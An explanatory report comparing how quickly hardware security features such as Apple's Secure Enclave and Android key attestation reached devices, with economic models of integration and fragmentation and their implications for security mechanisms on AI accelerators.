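# Vertically Integrated and Fragmented Ecosystems: How Fast Hardware Security Reaches Devices, from Phones to AI Chips

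## What hardware security features are and what counts as deploying them

Phones identify themselves to banks and other services with cryptographic keys, which are long secret numbers. Anyone who copies a key can impersonate its owner. Hardware security features store keys and do other sensitive work in a part of the chip that ordinary software cannot read. Apple introduced its version, the Secure Enclave, with the iPhone 5s in 2013, and soon had it in every iPhone it sold. Android, Google's operating system, runs on phones from many manufacturers, and comparable protection took far longer to reach most Android phones.

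A common explanation for why hardware security features reach iPhones and Android phones at different speeds is that Apple controls the whole product, while many separate companies build the parts of an Android phone. Whether that explanation holds also matters for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Researchers and policymakers want security features on these chips, and a single company, Nvidia, designs most of them. Predicting whether Nvidia would deploy such a feature at Apple's pace or Android's requires being precise about what the features do and what "deploy" means, because people use the word for several events that are sometimes years apart.

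### Key stores, roots of trust and attestation

A private key produces signatures and its matching public key lets anyone check them, so the scheme works only while nobody else has the private key. On a phone without special hardware, the private key has to be in ordinary memory while an app uses it, and an attacker who has taken over the operating system can copy it from there. An isolated key store prevents this by keeping the key inside the hardware. The app passes data in and gets a signature back. On Android, the key never enters the app's process, according to Android Developers' *Android Keystore system*.

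*KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2026), a study of key storage in about 490,000 Android apps, distinguishes two designs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a walled-off mode of the phone's main processor, with its own small operating system. A secure element is a separate processor with its own memory and storage, and it also resists attacks that exploit shared circuitry. The extra separation makes it slower. On Google's Pixel 8 phone, encrypting one mebibyte took 0.42 seconds in the TEE and 15.43 seconds in the secure element. Apple's Secure Enclave is closer to a secure element, although Apple builds it into the same chip as the main processor. With either design, an attacker who controls the phone can still make the hardware sign things, but cannot extract the key and use it elsewhere.

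The isolated part also runs software, which has to be checked before it starts. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes how an iPhone does this. A small, unchangeable program in the chip, the boot ROM, computes a fingerprint of the enclave's operating system at every start and verifies the signature on it. If the signature is wrong, the enclave stays unusable until the chip resets. Nothing checks the boot ROM itself, so it is a root of trust, which the US standards agency NIST defines in its glossary entry *roots of trust* as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". An iPhone's root also includes a random number, unique to the device, that is burned into the chip during manufacturing. Since the A9 chip, the enclave has generated that number itself, so neither Apple nor its suppliers ever see it. Trusting a hardware root means trusting the company that made it. A software update cannot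 add a hardware root to a chip that shipped without one.

These features do not help a bank that cannot see inside the customer's phone. The remedy is attestation, a signed statement, rooted in hardware, that lets someone far away check what a device, key or chip is. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary. It is a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The device is the attester and produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party decides what to do with the result, for example whether to allow a payment. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware that signed the evidence.

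Suppose a bank wants to know that a customer's key is stored in secure hardware on an Android phone. The steps below follow *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, Google's Android Developers guide for app makers, and the certificate format in *Key and ID attestation*, the Android Open Source Project's documentation for phone makers.

1. The bank's server sends the app a fresh random number, the challenge. An attacker who replays an old answer will not have the right number in it.
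2. The app requests a new key pair from the phone's key store and passes the challenge along. The secure hardware generates the pair and keeps the private key.
3. The hardware issues a certificate for the new key. It contains the public key, the challenge, the purposes the key may serve, the state of the phone's software, and a security level: software, TEE or StrongBox (Android's name for a secure element). A separate attestation key inside the hardware signs it. Further certificates vouch for the attestation key, up to a root certificate that Google publishes.
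4. The app sends the whole chain of certificates to the bank's server. Google warns developers not to run the checks on the phone, because a compromised operating system could fake the outcome.
5. The server confirms that each certificate signs the next and that the chain starts from Google's root.
6. The server looks up every certificate in Google's revocation list. Attackers do sometimes get hold of attestation keys, and Google typically revokes a leaked one within several days.
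7. The server reads the description of the key, and only the copy nearest the root counts, since an attacker can tack extra certificates onto the far end of a genuine chain. If the challenge matches and the level is TEE or StrongBox, the bank records the public key and can accept payment orders that carry its signature.

Here the bank's server is both verifier and relying party, and Google is the endorser. Older phones fail at step 5. A phone that launched with a version of Android before 7.0 usually has no hardware attestation. Android still produces a certificate of the same form, but signs it with a key published in Android's source code, so anyone could have forged it. The bank then has to turn the customer away or accept weaker evidence. Few banks will turn away a large share of their customers, so whether anyone checks for the feature depends heavily on how many phones have it.

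### Integration, fragmentation and dominance

Vertical integration means that one company controls successive layers of a product, such as the chip, the firmware (low-level software that runs beneath the operating system), the operating system, the device and the updates. In a fragmented ecosystem, many companies control different layers, and each must act before a feature works everywhere. A vendor can be dominant without being vertically integrated, because dominance means having a large share of one layer.

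Some companies in the chip industry are dominant without being integrated. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain that a few companies dominate, each at its own layer: Nvidia in chip design, TSMC in fabrication, and ASML and others in manufacturing equipment. TSMC manufactures chips to its customers' designs, so it could not put a root of trust into an Nvidia chip on its own initiative, however large its market share. An integrated company doesn't need a dominant product to deploy such a feature. Apple puts a Secure Enclave in every HomePod, its smart speaker, and could do so even if it sold very few of them.

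Whether Google is vertically integrated depends on the product. It controls the Android operating system, but other manufacturers make most of the phones that run it. For its own Pixel phones, Google also designs the security chip. Integration therefore describes a product line better than a company, and it is useful to compare Apple, the Android makers and Nvidia by who has to act at each layer.

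| Layer | iPhone | Android phone | Nvidia accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Apple | Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung, Google and others | Nvidia |
| Firmware | Apple | Chip designer and phone maker | Nvidia |
| Operating system or driver | Apple | Google, then each phone maker | Nvidia for the driver, others for the server's operating system |
| Device assembly | Contractors, to Apple's design | Phone makers or their contractors | Server makers, and Nvidia for some systems |
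| Operation | The phone's owner | The phone's owner | Cloud companies and other data-centre operators |
| Relying party | Banks, app makers, Apple itself | Banks, app makers, Google itself | A customer, an auditor or a regulator |

The table oversimplifies Android. Google offers an operating system for the TEE, Trusty, but phone makers may use others, according to Android Open Source Project documentation, and some of those lack the internal messaging that Trusty has. Before Android 7.0, Android's key store accepted whatever the manufacturer's component reported about the hardware, and a remote server had no reliable way to check it.

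Operation is easy to overlook, but somebody has to install the update and leave the feature on. On phones, this falls to millions of individual owners, whom Apple or Google can prompt directly, while on accelerators it falls to a much smaller number of large companies with their own reasons to accept or refuse a change.

Even Apple does not control the last row, since it cannot make a bank check anything. But an integrated company can act as its own first relying party. Newer iPhones use keys that depend on the exact version of the enclave's software, and Apple verifies that version when a phone makes requests to certain Apple services. Relying parties also have to keep their checks up to date. Google scheduled a new root certificate for February 2026 and told app makers to add it to their servers by January. A bank that missed the notice would start rejecting sound phones.

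### Four dates

People often confuse four dates when they argue about how fast a feature spread. The first shipment is when the first product with the feature goes on sale. Standard fit is when every new product has it, including the cheapest. Majority coverage is when more than half of the installed base (all units in use) has it. Relying-party use begins when services check for the feature and act on the result. The lead time is the period from the decision or specification to the first shipment.

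Depending on what counts as deployment, Android matched Apple on isolated key storage in phones, trailed it by five years, or still fell short a decade later. If a TEE counts, both first shipped it in 2013, when the iPhone 5s went on sale and, according to Blessing and colleagues, Android 4.3 gave apps TEE support. If only a separate processor counts, Android's first shipment was Google's Pixel 3 in 2018. Secure elements were still not standard on Android phones years later, as Samsung released the Galaxy A15 in December 2023 and the Galaxy A35 in March 2024 without one. For coverage, Blessing and colleagues cite an estimate by Hugenroth and colleagues that 96% of iPhones and 45% of Android devices had some form of secure element as of 2023.

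Use by relying parties lags further still. Blessing and colleagues found that Android apps requested attestation for 0.98% of the keys they created in the key store. This figure counts keys in app code, so it could stay low even if a few heavily used banking apps protected many people with attestation. Still, the researchers collected the apps in 2023 and 2024, and Android had supported attestation since version 7.0, released in 2016.

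Requirements for new products can mislead in the same way. Google's compatibility rules require hardware attestation, but the Android Open Source Project's *9.11. Keys and Credentials* exempts phones that launched on an earlier version of Android, unless they have a fingerprint reader that the rules cover. An old phone can therefore run a new version of Android without the feature, so estimating coverage from the share of phones on recent Android versions gives too high a number.

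Some arithmetic shows why the first shipment predicts so little. Assume that makers sell the same number of phones every year, that each phone lasts *L* years, and that a share *s* of new phones has the feature. After *t* years, coverage is

coverage = *s* × *t* / *L*

until *t* reaches *L*, when it levels off at *s*. If phones last four years and every new one has the feature, coverage reaches half after two years. If the feature goes only into expensive models that make up a fifth of sales, coverage stops at 20% and stays there however long one waits. A growing market shortens the wait: where the installed base doubles every year and nobody retires old units, the last year's sales already make up half of it.

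Proposals for AI chips depend mostly on the later dates. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on a workshop held in August 2024, discuss ways to verify where a chip is, in support of export controls, and how much computation a developer has used for training. If a chip does not respond to a regulator's location query, it may have been smuggled, or it may be an older model that cannot respond. A missing response becomes suspicious only once nearly all the chips that matter can respond, and it has consequences only if a regulator or seller acts on it. The first shipment of chips with the feature meets neither condition. O'Gara and colleagues also argue that research on hardware and software changes cannot wait until the need is obvious, because such changes take so long to reach commercial production. They note that some mechanisms may need only a firmware or driver update that builds on security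 hardware already in the chip. Coverage would then depend more on whether operators install the update than on how quickly owners replace their chips.

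## Why one decision-maker might deploy faster: economic theory

A bank can use a hardware-backed key only once every layer of the phone supports it, so if one company does nothing, the others have wasted their effort. Economists have studied this kind of dependence in factories, computers and internet protocols. Their work gives several reasons to expect a vertically integrated company to deploy a security feature faster than a fragmented ecosystem, and some to doubt it.

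### What a single owner avoids

Baldwin (2017), in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, models production as a series of essential steps, the slowest of which limits total output. She uses the model to explain why integrated corporations came to dominate manufacturing in the late nineteenth century, but a security feature inside a phone has much the same structure. Suppose two firms control neighbouring steps, and each must spend *a* to improve its own. If both invest, each gains a much larger *V*, for a net gain of *V* − *a*, but a firm that invests alone loses *a*. If neither is investing, neither gains by moving first, so a profitable project can stall. Contracts help only partly, because the firm that controls the slowest step can demand a large part of the gain, and the other firm, expecting this, invests less. If one company controls both steps,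 a manager can order both improvements.

How often separate firms get stuck depends on what they know about each other. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that an industry cannot stay trapped in an inferior standard if its firms have complete information and identical preferences. With incomplete information it can, a result the paper calls excess inertia. The bargaining argument is therefore stronger when a chip designer cannot tell whether phone makers want a feature than when the firms know each other's plans.

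A single owner can also start work on all the layers at once, knowing that it will finish the others. Separate firms can do this too if they first agree on how their parts will fit together. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) lists parallel work as one of the three main purposes of splitting a design into modules. But some modules are harder to split off than others. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002), the value of experimenting on a module depends partly on its "visibility", which is roughly how much of the rest of the system must change when the module does. A root of trust is highly visible because the firmware, the operating system, the attestation format and the bank's server all depend on it.

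Integration also changes who gains from security. Anderson and Moore (2006) observe in their review article *The Economics of Information Security* that systems are especially prone to fail when the person guarding them does not suffer from the failure. For example, a chip designer that leaves out an isolated key store does not bear the loss when a thief empties a customer's account.

Suppose a feature costs the chip designer, the phone maker and the operating system's owner $3 each per phone, and brings them $1, $4 and $7 respectively. The total gain is $12 against a cost of $9, but the chip designer would lose $2, so it refuses. A company that owned all three layers would net $3 and go ahead. With separate firms, the operating system's owner could pay the chip designer to take part, which is easy with three firms and hard with many. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*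 (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) makes this point about internet users, whose gains from a security technology are often spread too thinly for the winners to compensate the losers.

Even an integrated company captures only part of the benefit of a security feature, because customers and banks get some of it. It could recover more by charging a higher price if buyers could see how secure the device was, but Anderson and Moore compare software to the used-car market, where buyers will not pay extra for good cars because they cannot tell them from bad ones. An integrated company has a stronger motive to deploy the feature if it also sells services that depend on it, such as payments, than if it only sells phones.

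Early adopters of a security technology get little for their money while few others use it. Ozment and Schechter give the example of Bob, who receives an unsigned email that claims to come from Alice. He can't tell whether somebody forged it or Alice has not adopted signatures yet. He must either accept all unsigned messages, which defeats the purpose of signatures, or cut himself off from everyone who has not adopted them. A bank faces the same choice with phones that return no hardware attestation. Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) shows more generally that when a move to a new standard has to be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the costs of incompatibility. A large, well-coordinated group can get past this stage alone. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices, and SSH, a protocol for controlling remote computers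 securely, spread because an organisation got almost the full benefit as soon as it switched its own machines. Apple is in a similar position, since it checks the Secure Enclave's software version for some of its own services.

### A model of the first and last adopters

These arguments do not establish how large the difference in speed should be, but a small model helps. Suppose that *n* phone makers each decide independently when to add a feature, and that each one's delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one year. A maker that has not yet added the feature is then equally likely to add it in the next month, however long it has already waited.

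With *n* makers still waiting, adoptions arrive *n* times as fast as they would from one maker, so the first comes after 1/*n* years on average. That leaves *n* − 1 makers, and the next adoption takes a further 1/(*n* − 1) years. The final maker, once alone, takes a full year. Adding up the waits gives

average time to the last adoption = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

For five makers, this is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.33 + 0.5 + 1, or 2.28 years.

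| Number of makers | First maker adopts (years) | More than half have adopted (years) | Last maker adopts (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (integrated company) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 2.28 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 3.60 |

So fragmentation should bring an earlier first product and a later complete rollout. The last date grows slowly with the number of makers, increasing by only about 1.3 years from five makers to twenty. More surprisingly, the middle column shows that a majority of makers adopts before the integrated company does. The average share of makers that have adopted after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*), or 86% after two years, whatever the number of makers. But the number of makers affects how adoption is distributed. After two years, there is an 86% chance that a single company has adopted everywhere, but only a 48% chance that all five makers have.

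Whether fragmentation is slower therefore depends on the goal. A customer who wants to buy one secure phone is better off with five makers. A bank that wants to refuse phones without the feature has to wait for the slowest maker to add it, and then for owners to replace their old phones. If phones last four years, every phone in use has the feature after about 5 years with one maker and 6.3 with five. The time needed to replace old phones delays both cases and makes the gap between them proportionally smaller.

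### When the layers wait for each other

The model so far treats each maker as making one decision. Suppose instead that a phone needs work at four layers, each taking a year on average with the same kind of random delay. A company that works on all four at once finishes when the slowest is done, after 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 years on average. If each layer starts only when the one before it has finished, the work takes 4 years on average.

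Suppose both kinds of fragmentation are present, with five phone makers that each depend on their own chain of four companies acting one after another. On average, the first chain finishes after 2.0 years and the last after 6.5, while the integrated company, working in parallel, finishes after 2.08. The fragmented ecosystem's first phone maker now has almost no lead over the integrated company, and its last is more than four years behind.

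Real cases lie between these extremes. An integrated company cannot do everything in parallel, since engineers need a working chip before they can finish testing its firmware. Android's chains also overlap, because every maker uses Google's operating system and many buy chips from the same few designers. A delay in a shared layer holds up everybody equally, so it pushes back the first and last dates without widening the gap between them.

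### Reasons the advantage might not appear

A single owner can keep a feature from everyone by refusing to adopt it. Suppose each decision-maker has a 30% chance of never adopting a feature. With one company, there is a 30% chance that nobody gets it. With five independent makers, that chance is only 0.24%, but the chance that all five adopt it is 17%, compared with 70% for the single company. Refusal may also depend on timing. According to Anderson and Moore, a company that is still building a dominant platform has to please the developers of products that work with it, and security makes their work harder. Such companies commonly neglect security early on, then later add more than customers need in order to lock them in.

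An integrated company can also commit to a poor design. Baldwin's example is a computer with four components, where each redesign is equally likely to add or remove $20 of value. If the design is integral, the buyer takes all four new parts or none. If it is modular, the buyer keeps only the improvements. When two redesigns succeed and two fail, the integral computer gains nothing and the modular one gains $40. Averaged over all outcomes, the integral computer gains $15 and the modular one $40. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, a paper on the value of parallel design attempts, treats the expected best of *k* attempts as an order statistic, the same kind of mathematics as the date of the first adopter above. But according to Baldwin, uncertainty adds value where a user can reject a bad outcome and does damage where every step is essential. A bank can choose which phones to trust,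 but inside any one phone it needs the whole chain. The modularity argument therefore favours fragmentation between phones and integration within them.

The model assumes that makers' delays are independent, so it leaves out competition that pushes them to adopt. If rivals copy a leader quickly, their adoption dates bunch together, and five makers that move in step behave like one. Farrell and Saloner (1986) found that an installed base can produce excess inertia but also excess momentum, because users who stay with the old standard may be stranded. Competition can speed up the adoption of security only if somebody notices the difference. Phone buyers mostly cannot, but they would notice if their banking app refused to run. Competition can also satisfy the customers who care about security without pushing other companies to adopt it. Ozment and Schechter make this point about registrars,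 the companies that sell internet domain names. Customers can switch registrars easily, so only one registrar needs to support DNSSEC, a security extension to the domain name system, for every customer to be able to get it.

The most important counter-argument for Android is that a platform owner can impose requirements on many makers, as Google does through its compatibility rules. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways to make products work together: each firm decides for itself, a committee negotiates a standard, firms follow a leader, or converters bridge the differences. Google is closest to the leader. In the model, if five makers face a deadline of 18 months and all comply, the average date of the last adoption falls from 2.28 years to 1.38, while the first adoption still comes after 0.2 years. With an early enough deadline, a fragmented ecosystem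 could start sooner than an integrated company and finish almost as soon.

But a deadline does not reduce the cost of adding the feature. Ozment and Schechter note that whoever imposes a mandate must either fund the cost of complying or face resistance from those who lose by it. A leader that fears losing makers will set late deadlines and grant exemptions. Mandates can also fail to spread adoption beyond the group they cover. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, and it became common among merchants and financial institutions. But sites outside the mandate had mostly not followed by 2006, when there were fewer than 300,000 of the certificates that HTTPS servers need, compared with 40 million registered .com names.

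Finally, devices that share a design also share its flaws. If every design has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, an integrated company has a 10% chance that all its phones are vulnerable. Among five independent designs, there is a 41% chance that at least one has a flaw, but only a 0.001% chance that they all do. The expected share of vulnerable phones is the same, but the integrated company is more likely to have all its phones vulnerable at once. Anderson and Moore describe how insurers avoid this sort of correlated risk. Fast deployment can make this worse, because a company that puts a new boot ROM in every model at once cannot fix it later with an update. Android phone makers that buy the same chip also share its flaws, so Android has fewer independent designs than brands.

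### Predictions that evidence could contradict

These arguments lead to several expectations about phones, each of which could turn out to be false.

1. For features that one maker can ship without waiting for others, some Android phone should have them before the iPhone does. If Apple usually ships first even here, its advantage comes from something other than integration, such as more money or a stronger interest in security.
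2. The time between the first shipment and standard fit should be short for Apple and long for Android. A feature that Apple kept in its expensive models for years would count against this.
3. The gap should widen with the number of separately owned layers that have to change. Memory tagging, a way for processors to catch certain programming errors, needs changes to chips, operating systems and apps, which makes it a good test.
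4. Where Google sets a requirement, late Android adoptions should cluster around the date it takes effect. If they are spread evenly on both sides, the requirement did little.
5. Services should begin to depend on a feature sooner where one company controls enough devices to cross the threshold by itself.

We cannot work out the length of the delays from theory. The comparison above assumes the same average delay for Apple and each Android maker, but if Apple's engineers work faster, Apple would lead even if integration had no effect. We also cannot use theory to separate the effect of integration from Apple's other differences. Apple sells mostly expensive phones, so a security chip adds a smaller share to the price, and Apple is only a single case. Outsiders also mostly cannot see the features a company considered and rejected, which biases any comparison of shipped features in favour of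 single owners.

The models also assume that the decision-maker wants the feature, or has some fixed chance of wanting it. A company that owns several layers doesn't have to persuade other companies, but its own motives become the main obstacle. Anderson and Moore give the example of cash machines. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating, whereas British banks could generally insist that their systems were secure and the customer was mistaken. The British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud, because staff became careless when they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. Moore and Anderson (2011) add that banks promote online banking to save money on branches even when customers bear part of the resulting fraud losses. Such a bank has less reason to check attestations, even if many phones can provide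 them.

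## Apple's Secure Enclave: the documented rollout since 2013

Apple began selling one iPhone model with the Secure Enclave in September 2013 and kept selling other iPhones without it until February 2016. Apple is the clearest case of one company controlling the rollout, since it needed no other phone company's agreement. It still took more than two years to make the feature standard, and seven to let other companies' servers check for it.

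### What the enclave protects

A thief who steals a locked iPhone cannot decrypt its photos by moving the storage to another device, because the encryption keys depend on the random number that the factory burned into the original phone's chip. Even the enclave's operating system cannot read that number. It can only use a circuit to encrypt or decrypt data with it.

The thief might instead take over the phone's main operating system. The enclave has its own processor but shares the phone's memory chips, so it encrypts its region of memory with a new key that it generates at every start. It also stores each block of data with a tag that nobody can compute without the key. If it reads back a block with a wrong tag, it stops accepting requests until the phone restarts. The main processor communicates with the enclave through a narrow mailbox. Passing every file through the enclave would slow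 the phone down, so a separate engine between storage and memory encrypts and decrypts files, using keys that the enclave sends over dedicated wires. The main processor handles file keys only in encrypted form.

A thief can still try to guess the passcode. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities, which a computer could try quickly if nothing stopped it. The enclave enforces increasingly long delays after wrong guesses, and restarting the phone only restarts the current delay. Owners can also set the phone to erase itself after ten wrong guesses in a row, which gives a thief a 1 in 1,000 chance against a random four-digit code. According to Apple's security guide as of February 2016, quoted in Gruber (2016), the enclave enforces the delays only on phones with an A7 or later chip. Older iPhones had to rely on software outside an enclave.

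### From one model to every model

Apple (2013) announced the iPhone 5s on 10 September and put it on sale ten days later. The press release describes the camera, the new A7 chip and Touch ID, a fingerprint reader in the home button, at length. It mentions the Secure Enclave in one sentence, as the place where the phone keeps fingerprint data. Apple (2013) launched the cheaper iPhone 5c on the same day, with the older A6 chip and no enclave. The iPhone 4S, which also lacked one, stayed on sale. Only the most expensive of the three iPhones in Apple's range that autumn had a Secure Enclave.

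Five months later, Apple explained how the enclave worked. *Touch ID and A7 Secure Enclave Detailed in Updated Apple Security Document*, from MacRumors, a news site that covers Apple, describes the new material. Computerworld reported that the February 2014 edition of the document had 33 pages and that the previous one dated from autumn 2012. Apple could ship the enclave before publishing the details because no outside manufacturer had to build it from a specification, but this left outside researchers with little to examine in the meantime.

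Apple phased out iPhones without an enclave slowly. In November 2014, MacRumors' *Apple to Reportedly Stop Production of iPhone 5c in 2015* (2014) listed four current models, of which only the 5c lacked an enclave. By September 2015 the 5c had gone, and all five models in BGR's *iPhone 6s, iPhone 6 And iPhone 5s* (2015) had an enclave. MacRumors (2016) reported that Apple withdrew the 4s and the 5c from sale in India on 17 February 2016, so iDrop News' *After 5 Years, Androids Still Lag Behind iPhone in This Critical Area* is slightly too early in giving 2015 as the year Apple stopped selling iPhones without an enclave.

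Software support for iPhones without an enclave ended later still. Apple's *iOS 11 brings powerful new features to iPhone and iPad this fall* (2017) names the iPhone 5s as the oldest supported iPhone, and *iOS 11 is available tomorrow* (2017) gives the release date as 19 September 2017, a day short of four years after the 5s went on sale. The Independent reported that the iPhone 5 and 5c would stay on iOS 10 because they were among the last Apple devices with 32-bit chips. Apple apparently dropped them because of the move to 64-bit chips, not because they lacked security hardware. But the A7 had introduced both 64-bit processing and the enclave, so dropping 32-bit iPhones also dropped every iPhone without an enclave. A developer whose app required iOS 11 could therefore count on an enclave in every iPhone that ran it.

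The table matches these events to the four deployment dates. Standard fit and relying-party use each have two rows because their dates depend on the market and the relying party, respectively.

| Deployment date | Event | Time after first shipment |
|---|---|---|
| First shipment | iPhone 5s goes on sale, September 2013 | 0 |
| Standard fit, main range | Apple drops the iPhone 5c, September 2015 | 2 years |
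| Standard fit, including India | Apple withdraws the 4s and 5c, February 2016 | 2 years 5 months |
| Majority coverage | Estimated, late 2015 to late 2016 | About 2 to 3 years |
| Relying-party use by Apple | Touch ID approves purchases in Apple's stores, September 2013 | 0 |
| Relying-party use by other companies' servers | App Attest, with iOS 14 in September 2020 | 7 years |

Apple does not publish sales by model, so the date when most iPhones in use had an enclave has to be estimated. This estimate assumes steady sales, a four-year iPhone lifespan, and an enclave in 60% of new iPhones in the first year, 80% in the second and 100% after that. The installed base is then four years' worth of sales, and half of it is two years' worth. The first two years supply 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 years' worth of phones with an enclave, and the remaining 0.6 takes another 0.6 years. Half of the iPhones in use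 therefore have an enclave after 2.6 years, in spring 2016. This would take 2.1 years if phones lasted three years and 3.1 if they lasted five. The shares are guesses, but the result is not very sensitive to them. Rising sales would bring the date forward.

The lead time is also unknown, because Apple has not said when it decided to build the enclave. None of these intervals include the design work before September 2013.

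### How Apple moved at this pace

Apple designs the iPhone's main chip, and Apple (2026) claims in its *Apple Platform Security* guide that no company could give all its products the same security foundation unless it made its chips and software to fit each other. Apple has an obvious interest in this claim, but its Macs offer a rough check because for years it bought their main processors from Intel. The first Macs with an enclave were MacBook Pros from 2016, three years after the iPhone 5s, and Apple provided it by adding a second chip of its own, the T1. Only some Intel Macs had an enclave, whereas every Mac with Apple's own processor has one. Designing the main processor therefore seems to have helped, but Apple was also able to add an enclave to Macs with Intel processors. The comparison is imperfect because a laptop that rarely leaves a desk has less need of a fingerprint reader than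 a phone.

Control of the chip also let Apple keep improving the design. The additions below come from Apple's summary of the enclave, and the years mark when each chip first appeared in an iPhone.

| Chip | Year | What Apple added |
|---|---|---|
| A9 | 2015 | Protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use to recover keys |
| A10 | 2016 | Keys that work only with a particular version of the enclave's software |
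| A11 | 2017 | Detection of old memory contents that an attacker has put back |
| A12 | 2018 | A tamper-resistant storage part paired with the enclave |
| A13 | 2019 | A monitor that independently checks which software the enclave has started |

An iPhone 5s and an iPhone 11 both have a Secure Enclave, but they do not offer the same protection. Each later addition had to spread through the installed base from zero, so the table of deployment dates applies only to the original version.

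The small product range was at least as important. Apple launched two iPhones a year in this period and kept older ones on sale at lower prices, so the enclave reached its cheapest phones without Apple having to design a low-cost model that included it. By September 2015, the cheapest iPhone Apple sold was the 5s, its flagship from two years earlier, at $450.

The limits of this method were visible in India, where the 4s sold for as little as 12,000 rupees ($175) and the 5c for 20,000 rupees ($292). MacRumors, drawing on *The Economic Times*, reported that Apple withdrew both to raise its profitability and average selling price, and so left the fast-growing market for phones below 20,000 rupees. The 5s, which Apple had recently cut from 45,500 to 24,999 rupees, was meant to fill the gap. Apple therefore completed the rollout partly by giving up the customers who bought its cheapest phones.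 A manufacturer that depends on selling cheap phones cannot do that and would have to put the security hardware into those phones.

Touch ID gave Apple a reason to ship the enclave in 2013. Buyers can see that a phone unlocks with a fingerprint, though they can hardly judge how well it protects its keys. The fingerprint reader also needed somewhere safe to keep its data. According to the September 2014 edition of Apple's white paper *iOS Security*, the sensor encrypts each scan with a key it has agreed with the enclave, based on a secret the two have shared since manufacture. The main processor passes the scan along but cannot read it. The enclave compares the scan with the stored pattern and, if they match, releases the keys that unlock the phone's data.

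Apple put the chance that a stranger's finger would match a single enrolled finger at 1 in 50,000. The phone requires the passcode after five failed attempts, so five strangers would together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance, the same as one guess at a four-digit code. Touch ID also improved security indirectly, because owners had to set a passcode to use it, and typing the passcode less often made a long one less of a nuisance.

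Apple had a commercial use for the enclave from the start, because customers could approve purchases from its own stores with a fingerprint. MacRumors (2013) reported that outside developers would not get access at launch, but a year later their apps could have iOS confirm the owner's identity and return a yes or a no. In October 2014 a new edition of Apple's *iOS Security* (2014) added coverage of Apple Pay, the company's payment system. Its diagram of the phone shows a Secure Element as well as the Secure Enclave, so Apple Pay brought another security component.

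Apple's control of updates let it add uses for this hardware after selling it. The company releases each update for all supported devices simultaneously. On 21 September 2015, within a week of the release of iOS 9, Apple's *iPhone 6s & iPhone 6s Plus Arrive on Friday, September 25* (2015) reported that more than 50% of devices were already using it. Owners also cannot easily return to an older version. Before installing a version of iOS, the phone sends Apple's server a fingerprint of each part of the software, its own serial identifier and a fresh random number. The server signs the request only if Apple still permits that version, and the signature works only on that phone. The enclave's software goes through the same process. Updates could not add an enclave to the iPhone 5c, but when Apple opened Touch ID to other apps in 2014, the iPhone 5s, released the year before, gained the ability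 too.

### The storage change of autumn 2020

In autumn 2020 Apple changed part of this hardware without waiting for a new processor. The storage part that it had introduced with the A12 keeps a secret value, which the phone needs to decrypt its data. The second generation of the part adds what Apple calls counter lockboxes, which hold that value and count attempts to reach it:

1. The enclave combines the passcode that somebody has typed with the phone's unique number and sends the result to the storage part.
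2. The storage part adds one to its counter before it checks anything, so an attacker gains nothing by cutting the power after a wrong guess.
3. If the count is over the limit, which is ten on an iPhone, the storage part erases the lockbox, and the data can never be decrypted.
4. If the count is within the limit and the passcode is right, the storage part releases the secret value and resets the counter to zero.

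The limit on guesses thus no longer depends on the enclave alone, because the counter in the other part would still stop an attacker who made the enclave submit endless guesses.

MacRumors' *Apple Made Sudden Security Changes to its Chips in Fall 2020* (2021) called this an unusual change to processors in the middle of production and suggested that it was meant to defeat devices such as GrayKey, which break into iPhones by guessing passcodes. The new part went into at least the eighth-generation iPad, the Apple Watch SE and the HomePod mini, which used existing processor designs, as well as products with that year's new chips. It is unclear whether Apple also changed models already on sale, such as the iPhone 11, but its wording covers products "first released" that autumn, which suggests that it did not. Apple did not document the change until February 2021.

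The episode is weaker evidence than it seems of how fast Apple can change its silicon. Apple describes the storage part as a component paired with the enclave, with its own unchangeable code and an encrypted connection to the enclave. This suggests that Apple put a new companion part beside an old processor, which is much easier than making a new processor. The second generation came two years after the first, and Apple put it into phones, tablets, watches and speakers in a single season. Nobody outside the company knows when work on it began, and devices that customers already owned kept the part they had.

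### Attestation came seven years later

The 2013 enclave could keep a key, but a bank's server had no general way to check that the key was in an enclave. Apple's own stores were a special case. According to the 2014 white paper, when a customer approved a purchase by fingerprint, the phone signed a random number with an enclave key that all devices and the store shared.

Other companies gained a way to check Apple's phones in 2020, when iOS 14 introduced App Attest. A-SIT Plus' *iOS DeviceCheck / App Attest Deep Dive*, a technical guide for developers, confirms iOS 14 as the minimum version. Android had offered key attestation since 2016, so Apple was four years behind on this feature despite its vertical integration. Apple has not explained the delay. It controlled the hardware, the operating system and the update channel, so no other company was holding it back. The most likely explanation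 is that Apple could already check its own phones and felt less urgency about letting others do so, though this is a guess.

Apple's developer talk *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes the attestation process. As on Android, the secure hardware generates a key pair and the app's server sends a random challenge. But the phone then sends the challenge and data about its hardware to an Apple server, which checks the data and returns a signed attestation. The app passes this to its own server, which verifies that its signature traces back to Apple and that it names the right app. After that, the phone can sign individual requests without contacting Apple. Each signature carries a counter that must keep rising, so an attacker cannot reuse an old signature.

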